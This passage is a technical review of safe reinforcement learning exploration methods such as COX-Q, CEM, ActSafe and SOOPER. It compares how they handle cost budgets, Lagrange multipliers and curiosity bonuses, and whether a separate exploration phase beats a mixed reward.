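The critics' estimates may be wrong, so COX-Q also adjusts the maximum step according to the measured cost of recent data. The maximum should shrink when this cost is over budget and grow when it is under. The paper's objective has the opposite sign, so anyone implementing the method should check this part against the published code.

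COX-Q has five reward critics and five cost critics, each predicting 25 or 32 quantiles. For learning, it pools and sorts the reward predictions and the cost predictions separately, and can drop some of the highest reward predictions and lowest cost predictions. If the pooled cost predictions were 0, 0, 2, 4 and 9, dropping the two lowest would raise their mean from 3 to 5. The target policy learns from these pessimistic cost estimates, while the exploration policy takes its direction from optimistic ones.

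In navigation tasks, where costs and large rewards are rare, dropping predictions could slow learning, so Li and colleagues keep them all and train the policy and λ on a pessimistic estimate of worst-case cost. They acknowledge that pooling may make the critics too similar, so that their estimates differ too little in unfamiliar states.

### Results for COX-Q

Li and colleagues tested COX-Q on four running robots and five navigation tasks, with ten seeds each. In the running tasks, COX-Q needed less data than methods that learn only from data collected by their current policy. It kept the safety cost during data collection near or below the budget in the middle and later parts of training, and its final policies had almost no cost. The main text gives the budget as 5 per episode but the appendix gives 25, so the size of the safety margin is uncertain.

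An ablation compared COX-Q with two variants that used the same critics, one without directed exploration and one with ORAC's exploration. In the running tasks, COX-Q's and ORAC's exploration both raised the safety cost during data collection, but only COX-Q's kept it within budget. The critics accounted for most of the improvement in returns.

In navigation, the three versions performed almost identically. The reward and cost directions conflicted in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps, so COX-Q rarely had a conflict to correct. It also underestimated cost early in training and exceeded the budget. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation matters more than the exploration rule when costs are rare. Their conclusion agrees with the MICE results, although the algorithms differ.

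The driving experiments had a cost budget of 0.01 per episode, and each collision or departure from the road had a cost of 10. The table shows the number of these events during training and in 2,000 test episodes. CAL, the method of Wu and colleagues, uses cautious cost estimates but no optimistic exploration. The ORAC column shows results for ORAC's exploration combined with COX-Q's type of critic.

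| Scenario | CAL: training, test | ORAC: training, test | COX-Q: training, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,544, 193 | 3,215, 100 | 1,665, 103 |
| Intersection | 739, 24 | 3,589, 19 | 1,123, 14 |
| T-junction | 1,675, 36 | 3,837, 33 | 1,794, 21 |

COX-Q had about half as many unsafe events during training as ORAC in two scenarios and 69% fewer at the intersection. ORAC was also too cautious in overtaking and ran out of time in 887 of the 2,000 tests, while COX-Q never did. But CAL had the fewest unsafe events during training in all three scenarios. Optimistic exploration may therefore have produced safer final policies but caused more unsafe events during training. The better test results could also come from COX-Q's critics, which CAL doesn't have.

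Each method was trained only once per scenario, so some of these differences may be due to chance. None of the methods met the budget. COX-Q's 14 unsafe events at the intersection correspond to a cost of at least 0.07 per episode, seven times the limit. Li and colleagues set the limit this low to make reward and cost conflict more often. They also switched off the automatic adjustment of the maximum step, which would otherwise have reduced directed exploration to zero.

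### Where the methods disagree

The methods differ mainly in how they treat a cost the agent cannot predict well. Under ORAC, the agent explores on the assumption that the cost may be low. In COX-Q, that possibility influences the direction of exploration, but the mean estimate determines how far the agent goes. MICE adds cost only where the agent has already incurred some. A designer could combine MICE's memory with ORAC's optimism, since MICE responds to known danger and ORAC responds to disagreement among critics.

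Another approach is to veto individual actions. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* trains a critic to overestimate danger, and if the estimate for an action is too high, the agent draws another. The method has a proven upper limit on the probability of catastrophic failure at each stage of training. It may also keep the agent away from safe places whose danger the critic overestimates.

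The published results don't show which approach is best, because no task appears in all three sets of experiments and none of the papers compares MICE with ORAC or COX-Q. The navigation budgets allow the same average cost per step, since MICE allows 25 in 1,000 steps and the other two allow 10 in 400. Li and colleagues also made each simulated step 2.5 times as long, so their shorter episodes cover the same amount of time. However, the budgets aren't equally strict, because ORAC applies its limit to the worst episodes and MICE applies its limit to the average.

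### Testing the cost terms with a curiosity bonus

The optimistic reward estimates in ORAC and COX-Q are the closest these experiments come to a curiosity bonus, because they also favour actions whose value is uncertain. But they affect only the choice of actions during data collection. The target policy still learns from ordinary rewards, so this optimism does not change λ*, whereas a curiosity bonus can because it is added to those rewards.

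A direct test would use one algorithm, one set of critics and tasks with sparse rewards, and would vary:

- the bonus weight η, including zero
- the cost estimate, which the agent would raise, lower or leave alone where it is uncertain
- whether unfamiliar places are dangerous or harmless
- how quickly the bonus fades
- whether the dual update uses measured or predicted costs.

The optimistic reward term should be off in every run, because it would act as a second incentive to explore. The experimenter would need to record the cost of every training episode, the task return without the bonus, and the value of λ. Measuring the critic's error separately in familiar and unfamiliar states would show whether the bonus makes the critic underestimate cost more. With four bonus weights, three treatments of the cost estimate, two kinds of novelty and ten seeds, the test would take 240 runs per task.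 Varying the speed of fading or the dual update would add more runs.

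## Does a separate exploration phase work better than a mixed reward?

An agent can explore first and learn its task afterwards. It maximises only the bonus return J_b in the exploration phase and only the task return J_r in the task phase, keeping within the same cost budget in both.

A separate exploration phase keeps the bonus from distorting the final policy. In the three-option example with a coin flip, the bonus on C never fades, so an agent that adds it to its task reward stays at a task return of 0.8. An agent with separate phases goes back to mixing A and B once exploration ends and gets a return of 1.4. The designer also doesn't have to weigh the bonus against the task reward, and can reuse the exploration data for several tasks.

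The main drawback of a separate exploration phase is that it needs extra samples. Suppose C's bonus fades as 5/√n, A and B have no bonus, and the agent finds the best policy within budget before every episode. With a mixed reward, C is worth more than B for only two visits. At one visit per five episodes, these take about ten episodes, and the agent loses 0.6 units of task return per episode, or 6 in total. In an exploration phase of 100 episodes, the agent visits C about 20 times and loses 60 units, although a single visit is enough to learn that C's reward is 0. A novelty bonus doesn't depend on whether a discovery matters for the task.

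The multiplier also has to change between phases. If a lasting bonus of 5 on C is the only reward in the exploration phase, A is worth 0 and C is worth 5 − λ, so λ* is 5. In the task phase, λ* is 2. An agent that carries over λ = 5 with K = 0.1 chooses A for 150 updates before λ falls to 2. With a bonus of 1, λ would start the task phase too low, and the agent would exceed the budget. The designer should choose a new λ when the task phase begins, because λ* is measured in bonus per unit of cost during exploration and in task reward per unit of cost afterward.

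### Maximising entropy within a cost budget

Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, study exploration before anyone has defined a task. Their algorithm, constrained entropy maximisation (CEM), solves

maximise H(v) subject to E[c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d,

where v is the policy's visit distribution, H is its entropy and T is the number of steps in an episode. Estimating v directly is impractical when a state has dozens of dimensions. CEM instead uses the distance between each sampled state and its k-th nearest neighbour, since larger distances mean that the agent has spread its visits more widely.

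CEM updates λ from the average undiscounted cost of recent episodes. This suits limits such as battery capacity, because energy used late in a trip drains the battery as much as energy used early. But the policy update uses the gradient of discounted cost, because undiscounted estimates vary too much in long episodes. Yang and Spaan argue that the two updates are compatible when the episode length T is much greater than 1/(1 − γ) steps. The discounted excess cost is then roughly the undiscounted excess divided by T(1 − γ). With 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, it is a tenth as large, and a multiplier ten times as large compensates.

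The experiments covered five environments, with ten runs in each. BasicNav is a navigation task with a hazard in the centre. MountainCar and CartPole are classic control problems with a forbidden region added. PointGoal and CarButton are Safety Gym robot tasks with 36 and 56 state dimensions. Each unsafe step had a cost of 1, and no agent received a task reward.

Two of the baselines use SAC-λ, a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic, which rewards the policy for choosing varied actions. SAC-λ-RF uses only this reward. SAC-λ-IR adds a novelty reward of log(l + 1), where l is the distance from a state to its k-th nearest neighbour. With natural logarithms, a distance of 1 gives a reward of 0.69 and a distance of 10 gives 2.4. A third baseline, MEPOL, maximises state entropy without a safety constraint.

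| Agent | Final policy within budget? | Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| MEPOL | no | strong in all five environments |
| SAC-λ-RF | yes | improved in MountainCar and CartPole, failed in the other three |
| SAC-λ-IR | yes | generally better than SAC-λ-RF, but failed in the same three |
| CEM | yes | strong in all five environments |

SAC-λ-IR is a direct test of a curiosity bonus under a Lagrange multiplier, although its only other reward is for varied actions. It ended up safe but explored poorly in both robot tasks and even in the simple BasicNav. Maps of the states it visited in BasicNav and CartPole show that it left much of the safe area unvisited. Yang and Spaan describe both SAC-λ agents as too conservative.

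Several things could explain this result. Early violations may have raised λ so much that the novelty reward no longer justified going near a hazard. The problem may also be the reward, because no fixed reward makes an even spread of visits the only optimal behavior. The difference could also come from the learning algorithms, since SAC-λ-IR and CEM use different ones. The learning curves show entropy and cost but not λ, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

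### Using an exploration policy to learn a task

Yang and Spaan then tested whether a safe exploration policy helps an agent learn a task. The agent, called the student, learned PointGoal or CarButton with the exploration policy as its guide. Training pulled the student towards the guide's behaviour, and how strongly it did so depended on how safe the student was. The guide could also take over when the student began to act unsafely. Three students each had a different guide from the earlier experiments, and a fourth learned from scratch.

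| Guide | Task reward | Safety during training |
|---|---|---|
| Over-exploring (MEPOL) | high, learned quickly | little better than from scratch |
| Over-cautious (SAC-λ-RF) | lower than from scratch | very safe |
| Balanced (CEM) | high, learned quickly | safe |

The over-exploring guide behaved unsafely, so it could not take over from the student. The lack of takeovers may explain part of the safety difference between this guide and the balanced one.

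The comparison also leaves out the training needed to produce the guides. The exploration runs lasted 500 rounds of data collection in each robot task, whereas the charts for the task phase cover only about 40 rounds in PointGoal and 140 in CarButton. The rounds may differ in length, but the exploration phase clearly added substantial training. This is easier to justify if the designer plans to reuse the guide for many tasks.

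The results support using a guide that both explores and stays safe, but they don't show that separate phases work better than a mixed reward, because no student received a curiosity bonus alongside its task reward.

### ActSafe: exploring to find out what is safe

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason for a separate exploration phase. An agent that must stay safe throughout training can only use policies it has already shown to be safe. To reach a better policy, it may first have to gather data that have no value for the task.

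For example, suppose the budget is zero and option E has a reward of 4 and no cost, but the agent cannot yet rule out that E is dangerous. Option F is known to be safe and has a reward of 0. It works similarly to E, so trying F would show that E is safe too. An agent that maximises task reward alone keeps choosing A, which has a reward of 1, and never learns that E is safe. An agent that seeks uncertainty tries F and can then choose E.

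ActSafe, their method, learns a model that predicts the next state and estimates its own uncertainty. The method has two phases:

1. For a fixed number of episodes, the only reward is the model's uncertainty about the next state. The agent chooses the policy expected to encounter the most uncertainty.
2. The agent then maximises the task reward and receives no bonus.

In both phases, a policy is allowed only if its expected cost is within budget under the worst model consistent with the data. This is the pessimistic approach to cost described earlier.

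As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, an idealised version of ActSafe stays within the expected-cost budget in every episode. The theorem requires at least one policy known to be safe at the start, because an agent with no data cannot otherwise choose a safe first action. It also assumes that the environment's behaviour is smooth enough to model with a Gaussian process, which estimates a function and its uncertainty from nearby data points.

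After enough exploration, the final policy is close to the best one that the agent can reach by expanding its set of safe policies step by step. A better policy may exist that the agent cannot safely reach. The required exploration is also long, and the bound on the number of episodes grows at least as fast as the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

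### Tests of ActSafe

The first tests used Gaussian processes on a pendulum and a cart-pole. The agents explored for ten episodes, then used the learned model to plan how to swing the pole upright. On the pendulum, ActSafe incurred no safety cost while exploring. A version that used the model's average prediction and ignored its uncertainty violated the safety constraint, as did OPAX, which explores without one. ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward than either of the others. All three methods had an exploration phase, so the test shows the effect of being pessimistic about safety cost, not the effect of separating the phases.

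Gaussian processes don't scale well to camera images, so for vision tasks ActSafe uses an ensemble of neural networks and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. Untrained networks can't be used to judge safety, so As and colleagues gave every method a warm-up of 200,000 steps, or 4% of training, in which safety violations were not penalised. A designer would need a simulator or a supervised setting for this stage. After the warm-up, ActSafe violated the constraints much less than three existing methods in Safety Gym, although one of them, LAMBDA, had slightly higher returns.

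In three Safety Gym tasks with sparse rewards, ActSafe did far better than an agent that followed only the task reward. This shows that exploration helped, but the bonus could have helped just as much if the agent had received it together with the task reward.

The sparse cart-pole task allows a more direct comparison. The agent has to swing a pole upright while keeping the cart near the centre, and receives a reward only when it has done both. Large actions reduce the reward. The safety budget allows a cost of 100 over 1,000 steps. ActSafe explored for a million steps before it began to maximise the task reward. One baseline added model uncertainty to its task reward, another explored with random actions, and a third maximised the task reward alone.

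Only ActSafe and the agent with the mixed reward learned a useful policy, and ActSafe performed better. The action penalty in the task reward may explain part of the gap. Until the mixed agent finds the sparse reward, this penalty discourages the large movements that would help it explore, so the bonus has to outweigh it. ActSafe's exploration phase has no such penalty, so a separate phase could matter less in a task where the reward doesn't penalize exploration. The mixed agent's result also depends on its bonus weight, so one comparison on one task cannot establish a general advantage.

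A further test on the same task compared ActSafe with OPAX, which had no safety constraint. OPAX had not explored enough after a million steps but succeeded after 1.25 million. The constraint helped ActSafe explore by keeping it in a smaller area that contained the reward. In Moldovan and Abbeel's rover experiment, safety also helped exploration, but it did so by keeping the rover out of traps.

### Why ActSafe says little about the multiplier

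The Gaussian-process tests used a large fixed penalty for predicted violations. The vision tests and the sparse cart-pole test used a log-barrier solver, which replaces the Lagrange multiplier with a term that grows steeply as the policy approaches the budget. In its simplest form, it maximises

J + μ log(d − J_C),

where μ is a small positive number. The price of one more unit of cost is then μ/(d − J_C). It depends on how much budget is left now, not on past violations.

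In the three-option example, let μ = 0.1. Without a bonus, choosing B instead of A gains 2 per unit of cost, so the agent chooses B in 15% of episodes and leaves 0.05 of its budget unused. The penalty per unit of cost is then 0.1/0.05 = 2. If C receives a bonus of 5, the agent chooses C in 17.5% of episodes and the penalty rises to 4. An exact solver makes this change without exceeding the budget, and there is no accumulated multiplier to reset when the phases change.

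As and colleagues also ran ActSafe with an augmented Lagrangian solver. Even after the same warm-up, this version violated the constraints at times during training, while the log-barrier version stayed within them throughout but performed slightly worse. So a separate exploration phase did not by itself prevent violations with the Lagrangian solver. The change of reward between phases may have contributed to the violations, but the comparison did not test this because it varied the solver and not the phases.

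### Stopping exploration when it no longer helps the task

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) proposed an earlier two-step method. Its safety constraint is stricter than a budget on average cost, because every state the agent visits must have a safety value above a threshold. The agent knows how its actions move it between states but not which states are safe or rewarding.

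In the first step, the agent expands the region it has certified as safe. Among the states that could help certify new ones, it goes to the one whose safety value is most uncertain. It enters a state only if it can also return to the region it had already certified. In the second step, it stays inside the certified region and maximises reward there.

In the second step, the agent still adds an exploration bonus, based on its uncertainty, to its estimate of each state's reward. The method therefore separates learning about safety from learning about reward, but it trains the final policy with a bonus.

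Wachi and Sui also address irrelevant novelty. Exploring until every safety estimate is accurate can take a long time, so their algorithm regularly checks whether expanding the certified safe region further could improve the reward. It plans as if states inside the region had their lowest plausible reward and possibly safe states outside had their highest. If the best plan still stays inside, the agent stops expanding the region.

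If the agent can earn at least 3 per step inside the region and at most 2 outside, it can stop exploring, even if it is still uncertain whether the outside states are safe. If the outside states might yield 4, it continues. Wachi and Sui prove that stopping early preserves their guarantee of a nearly optimal policy. The check requires estimates of the task reward during exploration, so a designer cannot use it before defining the task.

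### Mixing the rewards and falling back on a safe policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) argues against an exploration phase without task reward, because it uses data and computing time to learn a policy unrelated to the task, and the agent may perform arbitrarily badly until the phase ends. Its method, SOOPER, adds model uncertainty to the task reward from the first episode.

SOOPER starts with a safe but cautious policy trained in a simulator or on existing data. This policy takes over whenever the cost already incurred plus a pessimistic estimate of the proposed action's future cost would reach the budget. For example, ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 25 and the agent has incurred 15. It can take an action with an estimated future cost of 8, but an estimate of 11 would trigger the safe policy.

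The agent practises in a learned simulation that ends whenever the safe policy would take over. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the safe policy would earn from there, so it learns to avoid takeovers when it can do better than the safe policy. This turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one, so SOOPER needs no Lagrange multiplier either.

Like ActSafe, SOOPER provably stays within budget in every episode with high probability. The total return it loses over N episodes also has a bound, which grows as Γ^(7/2)√N, where Γ measures how much the data could reveal about the environment. If Γ grows more slowly than about N^(1/7), the average loss per episode tends to zero. ActSafe's theorem bounds the lost return only for the policy it produces after exploration.

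The experiments used five simulated tasks in which the environment differed from the one used to train the safe policy. SOOPER met the constraint throughout training in all five. Its final performance matched or exceeded that of every baseline that also stayed safe. On a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around three obstacles, it roughly doubled the safe policy's reward while staying within the constraint, on average over five runs.

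The size of the bonus still mattered. On a cart-pole task, a medium-sized bonus worked best. With a small bonus, the agent explored too little. A large bonus reduced its reward during training, but this loss shrank over time.

Much of SOOPER's success may come from its starting policy. One test halved the size of the target that a robot had to reach. SOOPER learned the new task by improving a policy trained on the larger target. A version that learned from scratch, with the same policy only as a fallback, did not converge within 200 episodes.

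### What the comparisons isolate

Answering this question requires comparing an agent that explores in a separate phase with one trained on a mixed reward. Only one of these experiments includes both kinds of agent.

| Experiment | Agent with separate phases | Agent with a mixed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and Spaan, exploration | exploration phase only | none |
| Yang and Spaan, task learning | students with guides | none |
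| As and colleagues, sparse Safety Gym tasks | ActSafe | none |
| As and colleagues, sparse cart-pole | ActSafe | agent with an uncertainty bonus |
| *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, five simulated tasks | none | SOOPER |

Comparing the results in the ActSafe and SOOPER papers would not show whether a separate exploration phase works better than a mixed reward. ActSafe's vision agents begin with a warm-up in which violations carry no penalty, while SOOPER begins with a trained safe policy. The two methods also enforce safety differently, so a difference in performance could come from any of these choices.

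The published evidence therefore shows a narrow advantage for separate phases in one task with sparse rewards and an action penalty. The case for them is strongest when the bonus may never fade, when exploration serves several tasks, or when only the final policy matters. If the agent has to perform its task while it learns and a safe starting policy is available, a mixed reward has the better theoretical guarantee.
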